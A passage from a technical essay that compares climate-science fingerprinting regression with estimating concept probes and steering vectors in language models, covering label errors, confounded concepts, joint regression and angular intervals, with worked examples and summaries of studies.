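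Allowing for noise in the simulated fingerprint can also make the upper end of an interval much higher. In one of Allen and Stott's examples, the observed trend is 2 units with a noise variance of 1, and the average trend of four simulations is 1 unit with a variance of 1/4. The estimated factor is 2 whether or not the simulated trend is treated as exact. If it is treated as exact, the chance that the true factor exceeds 4.5 is about 0.6%. Allowing for its noise raises this chance to about 13%. If the noise-free simulated trend could plausibly be zero, the interval for the factor may have no upper limit.

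Total least squares also returns a corrected fingerprint. With s² = 1, it is

x̃ = x̂ + (β̂/n)(y − β̂x̂) / (1 + β̂²/n)

The correction moves the fingerprint partway toward the observations, y, and the matching correction to y makes the two exactly proportional. In the two-region example, if the fingerprint (6, 3) came from a single simulation, it would move to (5.8, 2.7), and the observations would move from (5, 2) to (5.2, 2.4). The scaling factor would rise only from 0.89 to 0.90 because the original fit was close.

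This would improve a steering vector only negligibly. For a mean difference from 1,000 texts per class, the factor is 2/n instead of 1/n, so scoring one new positive text would move the direction by about 1/500 of that text's residual. Adding the text to the data set would have a similarly small effect.

### When the correction goes too far

*Total least squares bias in climate fingerprinting regressions with heterogeneous noise variances* (McKitrick, 2024) reports simulations of regressions with unequal noise variances and predictors that could be negatively correlated, as they typically are in climate applications. Ordinary regression gave estimates biased toward zero, and this bias vanished as the noise in the predictors disappeared. Total least squares sometimes corrected this bias but more often introduced a large one, usually upward. It also did poorly when the true factor was zero,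 so McKitrick considers it unsuitable for testing whether a signal is present. *Total Least Squares Bias when Explanatory Variables are Correlated*, also by McKitrick, reports that with negatively correlated predictors, the upward bias grew as the noise in the predictors shrank. This criticism is separate from McKitrick's dispute over generalized least squares.

The algebra for one fingerprint shows how an overcorrection can arise. Let A = x̂ᵀΣ⁻¹x̂, B = x̂ᵀΣ⁻¹y, C = yᵀΣ⁻¹y and κ = s²/n. Setting the derivative of the criterion to zero gives

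κBβ² + (A − κC)β − B = 0

When κ is small, the solution is usually close to B/(A − κC). Ordinary regression gives B/A, so total least squares in effect subtracts κC from A as its estimate of the noise term. But C measures the total size of the observations, including their noise, so the method subtracts too much when the observations are noisier than assumed. Leaving a real cause out of the regression has the same effect, because that cause's contribution to y then counts as noise.

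Concept probes are very sensitive to this. In the earlier example, κ is 2/1,000, and for a text with a true amount of 1, the average values are A = 17.2, B = 9 and C = 4,105. The table shows what happens if the text's noise variance differs from the assumed one by the same factor in every direction.

| Noise variance of the new text, relative to Σ | Ordinary regression | Total least squares | Subtracting 2d/n from A |
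|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 1.00 |

The figures use average values and leave out the random error in each text's score. Doubling the noise variance makes the estimate nine times too large, because the amount subtracted then nearly equals A. Subtracting 2d/n avoids this problem because it depends only on the texts used to compute the mean difference.

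A climate scientist can defend total least squares by estimating the noise ratio instead of assuming it. Li and Li estimated the variance multipliers from the data in their simulations with the latent-factor model, and the average scaling factor was typically within 0.01 of its true value of 1. Estimating the ratio answers the criticism when a single multiplier describes the difference in noise. It doesn't help with activations if the noise also has a different shape, as with the reviews and the customer messages. Total least squares therefore seems a poor choice for probes, especially since researchers can measure the noise in a mean difference directly from the labeled texts.

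### Estimating equations

Some climate scientists now use a method closer to the simple subtraction. An estimating equation is a condition that the true parameter satisfies on average. Ordinary regression with a weight matrix W solves x̂ᵀW(y − βx̂) = 0, but with a noisy fingerprint and the true β, the left side averages −β tr(WΣ)/n instead of zero. Adding the missing term back gives

β̂ = x̂ᵀWy / (x̂ᵀWx̂ − tr(WΣ)/n)

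With W = Σ⁻¹, the trace is d, so this subtracts the same d/n as before. The correction works for any fixed W, even one far from Σ⁻¹. A bad choice of W makes the estimate less precise but does not bring the attenuation back.

Ma and colleagues developed a full version for climate data in 2023. It assumes that internal variability has the same statistics throughout the period. Its weights use only the covariance between places at the same time, and Li and Li note that leaving out correlation over time may reduce precision somewhat. When the method computes intervals, it takes the correlation over time from resampled control runs. It also estimates a scale parameter for how much the simulations vary compared with the real climate.

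Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations reaffirms anthropogenic effect*, applied this method to temperatures from 1951 to 2020. They detected human influence globally, but not natural forcings. Regularized total least squares gave similar scaling factors from the same data, but its intervals were narrower, so natural forcings also counted as detected. Li and colleagues think these intervals understate the uncertainty. They acknowledge that one analysis of real data can't show which intervals are more accurate, so they rely on Ma and colleagues' simulations.

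Their 90% range for human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2020 is 1.01 to 1.25 °C; observed warming was 1.21 °C. An earlier analysis with total least squares gave 1.01 to 1.40 °C. For greenhouse gases alone, the new range is 1.70 to 2.11 °C, which covers the upper end of the IPCC's likely range and extends slightly beyond it. Aerosols contributed between −0.89 and −0.42 °C, and natural forcings between −0.03 and 0.08 °C.

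In the regional analysis, Li and colleagues found an effect of human influence in most regions, though not in New Zealand. In four regions, including the Russian Arctic and the Tibetan Plateau, the simulated response was significantly too large. They left out three South American regions because the estimates there were unstable. Correcting for sampling noise in a fingerprint doesn't fix errors in the simulated regional pattern.

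### Random label errors

When a researcher estimates a concept direction from labeled texts, the labels are the predictors and the activations are the response, so label errors make this an errors-in-variables regression. Total least squares assumes that the errors in the predictors and the response have the same covariance up to scale. That assumption has no natural meaning here, because a label is a single number and its error has no covariance matrix comparable to Σ.

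Suppose a share a of the texts labeled positive really lack the concept, and a share b of those labeled negative really have it. Suppose also that the errors are random, so that a mislabeled text is otherwise like any other text of its true class. The averages of the two labeled classes are then

labeled positive: (1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀

labeled negative: (1 − b)μ₀ + bμ₁

where μ₁ is the average activation with the concept. Subtracting gives (1 − a − b)Δμ. The mean difference gets shorter but keeps its direction, as long as a + b is less than 1.

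Label errors also leave the direction of the closed-form probe unchanged. As shown earlier, this probe points along Σ_all⁻¹ times the mean difference, where Σ_all is the covariance of all the texts pooled. Pooling ignores the labels, so label errors can't change Σ_all. The probe fitted to the mislabeled texts therefore points along (1 − a − b)Σ_all⁻¹Δμ, the same direction as before. This result doesn't require Gaussian noise or equal covariances in the two classes, but it doesn't cover a logistic regression with little regularization and fewer texts than dimensions, which can fit the wrong labels exactly.

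In a finite sample, the shorter mean difference has about as much sampling noise as before, so the estimated direction is less accurate. With a = b = 0.1, the signal's length is multiplied by 0.8 and S by 0.64, the same loss as from discarding 36% of the texts. In the example with 1,000 texts per class, d′ falls from 2.2 to 1.9.

The shares a and b can be much larger than the annotators' error rate. Suppose 10% of texts contain the concept and annotators mislabel 10% of texts at random. Of 1,000 texts, they correctly mark 90 as positive and wrongly mark another 90 as positive. Half of the positive class is mislabeled, and the mean difference shrinks to 0.49 of its length.

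*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested how label errors affect steering vectors in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each of six behaviors, such as power seeking and survival instinct, the researchers computed the mean difference from 800 pairs of responses, one with the behavior and one without. They then swapped the two responses in a share r of the pairs, so that a = b = r. The formula predicts that the vector shrinks to 1 − 2r times its original length, which is 60% for r = 0.2 and 20% for r = 0.4.

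Anderson and colleagues' measurements agree with this. For survival instinct, the estimated vector's cosine with the clean vector hardly changed, but its length along the clean vector fell sharply. Steering got significantly worse for most behaviors once r exceeded 0.2. However, they had fixed the steering strength at the best value for the clean vector, and they point out that retuning it could make steering almost immune to this kind of error. They also tried a robust average that gives less weight to activations far from the center, which restored most of the lost length and brought steering close to its clean level, except at r = 0.4.

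Replacing pairs with random strings of characters also shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. The two sides of such a pair don't differ on average, so the pair is expected to add nothing to the sum of the differences, but it still counts in the number of pairs that the sum is divided by.

There is less evidence from probes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) used linear probes as a standard for judging sparse autoencoder features. Randomly flipping 5, 10 or 15% of the probes' training labels only slightly reduced the correlation between the probes and the features.

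In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found that label errors did much more damage to image models that first predict concepts, such as a bird's wing color, and then use them to name the species. Flipping 40% of the concept labels reduced average accuracy from 96.5% to 85.4% on the concepts and from 74.3% to 4.0% on the species. About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the loss, with accuracy of only 39.6%, compared with 98.6% on the rest. Park and colleagues suggest that noise may particularly affect rare concepts, which fits the arithmetic above. These networks learned their internal representations from the noisy labels, whereas a probe leaves the language model unchanged, so we probably can't infer much about probes from these losses.

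When a + b = 1, the labels carry no information about the concept. Shuffling all the labels produces this case whatever the balance of the classes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports such a test on probes that predict whether a medical answer is correct. Shuffling lowered the AUROC from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.49. But one model's best layer still reached 0.62 with shuffled labels, so choosing the best of many layers can make a meaningless probe look useful.

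The paper concludes that the probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure, but the test can't establish that. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and anything that accompanies correctness, such as answer length, so a probe that detected only length would show the same fall.

### Errors that depend on another feature

Real annotators don't make mistakes at random. Suppose that having the concept shifts a text's activation by a vector p, and being long shifts it by q. We have 1,000 texts, with 250 for each combination of length (long or short) and concept (present or absent). The annotators label every text correctly except for 100 long texts without the concept, which they mark as positive.

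The positive class now has 600 texts, of which 500 have the concept and 350 are long. The negative class has 400, none with the concept and 150 long. The mean difference is

(500/600)p + (350/600 − 150/400)q = 0.83p + 0.21q

With only 10% of the labels wrong, the direction turns by 14 degrees if p and q are perpendicular and equal in magnitude, and by 37 degrees if they are perpendicular but length moves activations three times as far as the concept does. The same number of random errors would not turn the direction at all. The probe also turns, by an amount that depends on how much length varies within each class.

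Anderson and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of rotation by replacing some of the pairs with pairs for another behavior. If a fraction r of the pairs is replaced, the expected vector is (1 − r) times the intended mean difference plus r times the mean difference for the other behavior. If both mean differences had the same length, replacing 30% of the pairs would turn the vector by about 24 degrees for two behaviors with a cosine of −0.67, and by about 11 degrees for two with a cosine of 0.80. In their experiments, the replacements turned the vectors systematically, and steering also induced the unintended behavior. The robust average helped when the two behaviors had roughly opposite directions but was less reliable when they were similar, because the wrong examples were harder to distinguish from the right ones.

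Automatic labels can have one-sided errors too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that the stored labels used to train and evaluate its probes mark some correct answers as incorrect. If a checker rejects correct answers mainly because of their format, for example, the probe will partly learn to detect format. A researcher can check for such errors by carefully relabeling a random sample and comparing the original labels' error rates across formats, lengths and topics.

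Without such a check, we can't tell from the activations and labels alone whether annotators confused length with the concept or texts with the concept really are longer. In the second case, a probe can go wrong even if every label is correct. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truth probes failed on simple changes such as negation, which suggested that the probes had learned features that merely accompany truth in the training data.

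### The leak between correlated concepts

Random errors can also turn a direction when a researcher estimates several concepts in one regression. Suppose annotators rate texts for politeness and formality on continuous scales, and the true ratings, z₁ and z₂, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The activations follow

h = μ + z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + u

where p₁ and p₂ are the directions to estimate. The formality ratings are exact, but the politeness ratings contain independent random error with variance 0.25, so their total variance is 1.25.

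With many texts, least squares multiplies the inverse covariance of the observed ratings by their covariance with the true ratings. The two covariance matrices, written by rows, are

observed with observed: (1.25, 0.6), (0.6, 1)

observed with true: (1, 0.6), (0.6, 1)

The first has determinant 1.25 − 0.36 = 0.89. Multiplying its inverse by the second gives (0.72, 0) and (0.17, 1), so the estimates are

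politeness direction: 0.72p₁

formality direction: p₂ + 0.17p₁

The estimated politeness direction is too short but points the right way. The noise in the politeness ratings also distorts the estimated formality direction, even though the formality ratings were perfect. Because politeness and formality tend to occur together, the regression attributes some of the effect of politeness to formality. Steering with the estimated formality direction would therefore also make the text more polite.

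For correlation ρ and error variance τ², the general results are

length kept by the first direction: (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

amount added to the second: ρτ² / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

Without correlation, the first direction would keep 0.80 of its length and none of it would leak into the second. With a correlation of 0.9, it would keep 0.43, and 0.51 would leak into the second. The same happens to scaling factors in climate science when two fingerprints are similar and one is noisier, so that part of the response to one forcing is attributed to the other.

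Repeated ratings can be used to estimate the noise variance, which is again subtracted from the denominator. If two annotators rate politeness independently with the same accuracy, the difference between their ratings has variance 2τ², here 0.5. Subtracting τ² = 0.25 from the variance of one annotator's ratings turns 1.25 back into 1, and the regression recovers p₁ and p₂. Averaging the two annotators' ratings without this correction would reduce the leak from 0.17 to 0.10. Both approaches require the annotators' errors to be independent. If both tend to read long sentences as polite, that shared error cancels in the difference between their ratings, so the estimate of τ² does not include it.

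## Separating a concept from others that occur with it

Noisy politeness ratings distorted the formality direction because polite texts also tend to be formal. Even with perfect labels, estimating one direction at a time mixes each concept with others that usually occur with it. Climate scientists have the same problem with greenhouse gases and aerosols, which both increased during the industrial era. They fit the patterns for all the causes in one regression to divide an observed change among them.

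### Several patterns in one regression

Let the fingerprints be the columns of a matrix X and the scaling factors the entries of a vector β, so that y = Xβ + u. Whitening and then fitting by least squares gives

β̂ = (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀΣ⁻¹y, with covariance (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹

With one column, this is the earlier formula. Now suppose there are two fingerprints, each with squared length S after whitening, and the cosine between the whitened fingerprints is r. Inverting the two-by-two matrix gives

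variance of each factor: 1 / [S(1 − r²)]

variance of their sum: 2 / [S(1 + r)]

variance of their difference: 2 / [S(1 − r)]

For r = 0.9, these variances are 5.3/S, 1.05/S and 20/S. A factor fitted alone has variance 1/S, so adding a similar pattern multiplies its variance by 5.3, while the sum of the two factors stays well determined. We can accurately estimate how much of the common shape is present in the observations, but dividing it between the causes depends on the small part in which the patterns differ. With more patterns, the variance of factor j is 1/[Sⱼ(1 − Rⱼ²)], where Rⱼ² is the share of its whitened pattern's squared length that a combination of the other patterns can reproduce.

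Leaving out the second pattern avoids the larger variance but introduces a bias. The estimate of the first factor then averages β₁ + rβ₂, so with r = 0.9 it includes 90% of the other cause's effect. Its interval is narrow but centered on the wrong value.

Aerosols cool the climate, so their fingerprint is roughly the reverse of the greenhouse fingerprint, and the correlation r between the two is negative. The data then determine the difference between the two coefficients better than their sum, and therefore determine the net warming better than either the greenhouse or the aerosol contribution.

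Land warmed by about 1.5 °C between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020. *Improving the estimation of human climate influence by selecting appropriate forcing simulations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes 1.4 to 2.3 °C of warming to greenhouse gases and 0.2 to 1.2 °C of cooling to aerosols. The two ranges can't be combined freely, because the strongest greenhouse warming with the weakest aerosol cooling would give a net warming of 2.1 °C, and the opposite combination would give 0.2 °C, neither of which is close to the observed warming. A reader therefore needs the covariance of the two estimates as well as their separate intervals.

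Li and colleagues also had to choose which simulations to use as fingerprints. To avoid tailoring the choice to the short observational record, they used a perfect-model study, where a climate model's output stands in for the observations and the true contributions are known. The best set overall consisted of simulations with all forcings, with aerosols only and with natural forcings only. The greenhouse contribution can then be calculated by subtraction. A set containing greenhouse-only simulations instead would give the same answer if the fingerprints were exact and the responses added up perfectly.

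### Dividing one activation among known directions

The same formula divides the activation of a single text among several concepts. The observation is h − μ₀, and the columns of X are the mean differences of the concepts. How well the formula separates the concepts depends on how similar these directions are after whitening, which can be very different from their similarity in the original coordinates.

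In the review example, positive sentiment shifted activations by (6, 3). Suppose politeness shifts them by (3, 6). These vectors have a cosine of 0.8 in the original coordinates but are perpendicular after whitening. The sentiment probe (2, −1) gives politeness a score of 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, and the politeness probe (−1, 2) also gives sentiment a score of 0, so fitting both concepts together doesn't reduce precision. Conversely, a concept with the direction (1, −2) is perpendicular to sentiment in the original coordinates but has a cosine of 0.62 with it after whitening.

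When the whitened directions really are similar, separate probes can mislead. Suppose anger and fear have a whitened cosine of 0.9 and each has S = 9. For a text with an anger of 1 and no fear, the estimates are on average:

| | Anger | Fear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probes | 1 ± 0.65 | 0.9 ± 0.65 | – |
| Joint regression | 1 ± 1.50 | 0 ± 1.50 | 1 ± 0.67 |

The separate probes appear to detect both emotions. The joint regression detects neither, but its interval for the sum excludes zero. A user can conclude that the text contains anger, fear or a mixture of them, but can't tell which from this activation. A wide interval here is not evidence that anger is absent. For a collection of similar texts, averaging about five of them gives the precision of a single separate probe, without its bias.

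### Estimating several directions from several labels

Estimating the directions themselves requires a different regression, the one used for politeness and formality:

h = μ + z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + u

As with a single concept, Σ cancels from the estimates. Their precision depends on the correlation ρ between the labels rather than on the similarity of the directions. The variance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as with uncorrelated labels, which is the same formula as before. A researcher can reduce the correlation between labels by choosing other texts, whereas the similarity of two directions is a property of the model and the noise.

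Suppose we have 1,000 reviews, half of them positive and half of them long, and most of the long ones are positive. Let p be the shift in the model's activations from positive sentiment and q the shift from length. The mean difference between positive and negative reviews is then p + ρq, where ρ is the correlation between sentiment and length.

| Exceptions | Correlation ρ, also the amount of q in the mean difference | Number of balanced reviews that would give the same precision |
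|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 190 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 360 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 750 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 1,000 |

Joint regression removes q by comparing positive and negative reviews of the same length. With 100 exceptions, it compares 450 long positive reviews with 50 long negative ones, and 50 short positive reviews with 450 short negative ones. The two groups of 50 limit the precision, so adding a few more exceptions improves it much more than adding long positive or short negative reviews.

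In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) applied this kind of regression to 256 visual concepts in a model that represents images and captions, adding a ridge penalty to stabilize the estimates when labels are rare or correlated. On the same embeddings (the model's vectors for images), the root-mean-square cosine between concept directions fell from 0.171 with mean-based directions to 0.111 with joint regression. About a third of the apparent overlap therefore came from concepts occurring together in the data.

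The mean-based directions were still better for detecting concepts in new images. Their average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.868 for the full ConceptBasis method, which also trains an added network to separate the concepts. Zhou and Gerych expected this, because sky in an image often does indicate an airplane. Such correlations can help a monitor used on the same kind of data, but they become harmful when the data change or when someone reads the score as evidence of the concept itself.

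In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured how much importance separate probes can wrongly assign to irrelevant concepts. They simulated image classifiers with a pool of 100 labeled concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the model's representations. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones rose by a factor of 8 to 12. With their joint method, ICON, it rose by a factor of at most 1.2.

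ICON reports the share of a layer's variance that each concept explains, given the others, and the share that none of them explains. A large unexplained share can show that the list of concepts is incomplete, which separate probe scores can't do. When two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the stronger contributor. This gives a definite answer where ordinary regression would give two wide intervals, but the answer will be wrong if the weaker concept was responsible. The rule does save a lot of data. In one hidden layer of the simulated models, ICON needed about 250 samples to reach the accuracy that the more conventional partial R² reached with about 5,000.

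### Making vectors orthogonal afterward

A common alternative is to estimate each direction separately and then make the vectors orthogonal. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes ordinary mean-difference vectors as entangled, with several concepts in one direction. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of the steering vectors for coordination and power, which have a correlation of 0.87. It applies a linear transformation to make them orthogonal before steering.

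In the data set with 100 exceptions, the mean-difference vector for sentiment is p + 0.8q and the one for length is q + 0.8p. If p and q are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these two vectors is 0.98. Removing the length vector's component along the sentiment vector leaves a multiple of q − 0.8p. The two vectors are now perpendicular, but adding the sentiment vector still makes a review longer, and adding the new length vector makes it more negative. Starting with the length vector instead would give a different pair.

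A symmetric method, which finds the closest perpendicular pair, would recover the directions of p and q in this case. It would fail if p and q weren't perpendicular, as with the shifts (6, 3) and (3, 6). Joint regression recovers the right directions in both cases if the labels for both concepts are accurate. If the length labels were noisy, the estimated sentiment direction would again include some of q.

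Orthogonal vectors can still be useful for scoring. Zhou and Gerych tried to find the right image among 278 by summing each image's scores on ten attributes. The right image was in the top five in 57.5% of cases with their jointly estimated directions, and in 65.7% with the closest orthogonal set. This fits the distinction between patterns and filters, because a filter should be orthogonal to other concepts' patterns, but the patterns need not be orthogonal to each other.

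### Removing a confound without labels for it

Joint regression needs a label for every confound. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to do without them by using texts about other concepts. Let μ_G be the average of all the class averages, and let S_c be the scatter of class c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its texts. For a target concept t, their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, computes

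A = S_t − r × (average S_c over the other classes)

It takes the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of W. These span the k-dimensional space in which the target's scatter most exceeds r times the scatter of a typical other class. The steering vector is the part of the target's displacement that lies in this space:

v = WWᵀ(μ_t − μ_G)

Xenos and colleagues tested the method by introducing a confound. They took ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark, grouped the texts into five topics, and built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of the texts from a single topic. They scored steered outputs from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, then took the harmonic mean of the three scores.

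| Steering vector | Score with skewed topics | Loss compared with natural topics | Cosine with the planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement without projection | 0.306 | 46% | 0.85 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.543 | 12% | 0.07 |

Explicitly removing the known topic direction from a vector gave a score of 0.583, so the projection achieved most of the possible gain without topic labels.

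This is good evidence that the method can remove a confound that also varies among the other classes. With r = 1, it tends to discard directions in which the other classes scatter more than the target does. But if the texts for the target concept are long and all the other texts are equally short, length contributes a lot to the target's scatter and almost nothing to the other classes', so the method keeps it. Whitening fails in much the same way when length hardly varies within each class.

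The weight r also needs tuning. In the main experiments, the best values for individual concepts ranged from 0 to 300. With fixed settings of k = 32 and r = 1, the method still beat the other activation-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and increasing the number from 20 to 50 reduced it slightly. This may be because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts related to the target, whose texts vary along the direction the method should keep.

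### A shared direction across contexts

Sometimes the confound is the context itself, such as the style of a prompt. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, call each context an environment and fit a probe with two parts. One vector, w₀, is common to all environments. The other, w_z, is specific to environment z and perpendicular to w₀. Both have length one, and the predicted probability that the concept is present is

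σ(w₀ᵀh + w_zᵀh + b)

where σ is the logistic function. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), trains both parts together. It can also add a penalty that discourages w₀ from working better in some environments than in others. In a new context, a user can apply w₀ alone.

In the main test, the concept is correlated with another feature in the training data, and one test set reverses that correlation. For grammatical number, 95% of the singular training examples were simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones contained a relative clause. For harmful requests, 95% of the harmful prompts used an adversarial style, such as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. In the reversed test set, each of these shares was 5%. A vector that detected only the sentence structure or prompt style would therefore be right 95% of the time on test data like the training data and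 5% of the time on the reversed data. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on data like the training data and then on reversed data.

| Method | Grammatical number, GPT-2 | Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 93 → 6 | 95 → 44 | 95 → 24 |
| Logistic regression | 93 → 19 | 95 → 47 | 95 → 34 |
| Shared direction fitted first, others made orthogonal afterward | 93 → 13 | 94 → 47 | 95 → 33 |
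| CARE, shared direction | 99 → 85 | 91 → 82 | 96 → 45 |

In GPT-2, the mean difference detected almost nothing but the environment, even though it was 93% accurate on held-out phrases from the original mixture. The method in the third row uses the same environment labels as CARE, but only after pooling the data has already confounded the shared direction. CARE did much better in two of the three cases, but was still below chance in the third.

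The training labels correlate at 0.9 with the environment, so by the earlier formula, the 600 training phrases would let a joint regression estimate the concept direction about as precisely as 114 balanced phrases would. That may well be enough for a usable direction. The comparison methods do not include a plain regression of activations on concept and environment, so it's unclear how much of CARE's advantage requires its more elaborate training.

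A test with wrong environment labels makes this explanation less certain. Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the environment labels and left the concept labels alone. With half flipped, the environment labels carry no information, yet the shared direction's accuracy on reversed data was 75.0% in Ministral-3B, compared with 77.6% for correct labels, and in GPT-2 it rose from 83.5% to 88.0%. They interpret this as the expected stability of the shared direction. But if random environment labels work about as well, something other than knowledge of the environments must protect this direction from the confound, perhaps the fixed length of the vectors in training. Their proof that CARE recovers the shared direction doesn't resolve this question, because it assumes equal numbers of both classes in every environment.

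A confounded vector can also work well as an intervention. In the reversed GPT-2 test, exchanging the component along the mean difference between paired singular and plural phrases made the model prefer the wrong verb form, while exchanging the component along CARE's shared direction did not. The mean difference evidently contained grammatical number as well as sentence structure. An intervention that changes the verb shows that the vector contains the concept, but the vector may also contain other concepts.

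### A probe trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) conclude in *Probing the Probes* that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. For each of 148 visual concepts, they trained a probe on images with and without the concept. They then trained a second probe only on images without the concept, to separate those the first probe had wrongly marked as positive from the others. Although none of its training images contained the concept, the second probe detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first. The average cosine between the two probes was 0.62.

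The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that accuracy can't establish what a probe detects. Suppose a probe w has no confound and the noise is Gaussian. Among texts or images without the concept, those with a high score differ from the rest, on average, by a multiple of Σw. For the closed-form probe, Σw equals the concept's own mean difference, Δμ. A second probe trained on the false positives would therefore detect the concept well, so the result could occur even without spurious correlations.

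### Correct answers and probable answers

Some confounds are properties of the model rather than of the text. A capable model usually gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a direction for correctness may track probability instead. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* makes this argument for correctness, social bias and safety. It defines an answer's mass as the total probability of all continuations that lead to it.

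In one experiment, the researchers trained correctness probes on two sets of answer pairs, one in which the model strongly favored the correct answer and one in which it strongly favored the wrong answer. The label "correct" meant the same thing in both sets. On the same test questions, probes from the first set chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that ranks answers by their average log-probability per token, while probes from the second set did worse than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models and three data sets.

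They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable answer as the positive example. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. A probe trained in the same way on pairs with large differences in probability mass, whether or not they included the correct answer, reached 79%. Neither probe used correctness labels, so learning to rank answers by probability was enough to pick most of the correct ones, even when every answer in the training pairs was wrong.

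The effect of steering also depended on the model's existing preference. In Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector built to favor correct answers gave the larger boost to whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

These experiments are strong evidence that such directions do not represent correctness independently of the probabilities the model assigns to answers, but weaker evidence against the idea that a direction represents what the model represents as true. When a model gives a wrong answer a high probability, it may also represent that answer as true, and a direction for truth as the model represents it would then reverse in the same way. Distinguishing such a direction from one for probability requires cases in which the model gives an answer a high probability for another reason, such as a prompt that instructs it to lie.

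### When a concept and its confound always coincide

If every positive review is long and every negative one short, the labels z₁ and z₂ are equal in every text, and the model becomes

h = μ + z₁(p + q) + u

The data determine only the sum of the sentiment direction p and the length direction q. For any vector v, replacing p with p + v and q with q − v fits equally well. This holds for any Σ, so no weighting, shrinkage or whitening can separate sentiment from length. A penalty or an orthogonality rule will still return two vectors, but the split between them comes from the rule. The interval for each direction should therefore be unbounded along v, and a narrow interval would reflect an assumption about the split.

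Climate scientists rely on simulations for patterns that differ, but researchers studying a language model can change its inputs. They can write short positive reviews and long negative ones, or rewrite each review at twice its length without changing the opinion. The average change in activation from the rewriting estimates q directly, and subtracting it from the mean difference leaves p. The rewriting must change only length, because if the longer versions also sound more enthusiastic, the estimate of q will include some of p.

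The same approach works for answer probability. A false statement in the prompt can make a wrong answer more probable without changing which answer is correct. Comparing activations with and without the statement shows how much a supposed correctness direction responds to probability alone, although the statement may also change what the model represents as true.

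## Putting an interval on a direction

Balanced or rewritten texts can separate sentiment from length, but a second set of texts written in the same way would still give a somewhat different direction. An interval describes how different that second direction is likely to be. The natural interval for a direction is an angle, but it means little until we specify what the direction estimates.

### What the direction estimates

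A mean difference from a finite set of texts estimates the mean difference that unlimited texts of the same kind would give in the same model, after the same layer and at the same token position. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) show how much these details can matter in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They computed steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using the same multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The formats differed in whether the prompt ended with an answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and whether it included five worked examples.

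With 200 to 500 questions, repeated estimates in the same format had cosines above 0.99, or angles below about 8 degrees. Between formats, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, or angles from 86 down to 31 degrees. An interval from resampling the questions in one format would have excluded the vectors from all the other formats.

Part of the gap comes from the token position. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that producing an answer requires different computations from producing the token after it. But even the vectors from three closely related formats that all ended with an answer had cosines of only 0.61 to 0.86 with each other. No format steered clearly better than the rest, so there is no good reason to treat one vector as the true direction and the others as errors. The vectors estimate different quantities, so an interval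 should be reported with the format it applies to.

### The angle between the estimate and its target

Let D̂ = Δμ + e be the mean difference estimated from n₁ texts with the concept and n₀ without it. If the texts are independent, the error e has covariance Σ(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). The squared length of e therefore averages tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where tr(Σ) is the total noise variance over all coordinates.

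With thousands of dimensions, and no single direction holding most of the noise, e has almost the same length in every sample and is nearly perpendicular to Δμ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of D̂ is then about ‖Δμ‖² + ‖e‖², and the cosine between the estimate and its target is

‖Δμ‖ / ‖D̂‖ ≈ 1/√(1 + R), with R = tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) / ‖Δμ‖²

Equivalently, the tangent of the angle is √R. For an example with tr(Σ) = 100 and ‖Δμ‖² = 4:

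| Texts per class | R | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 17.5° |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 5.7° |

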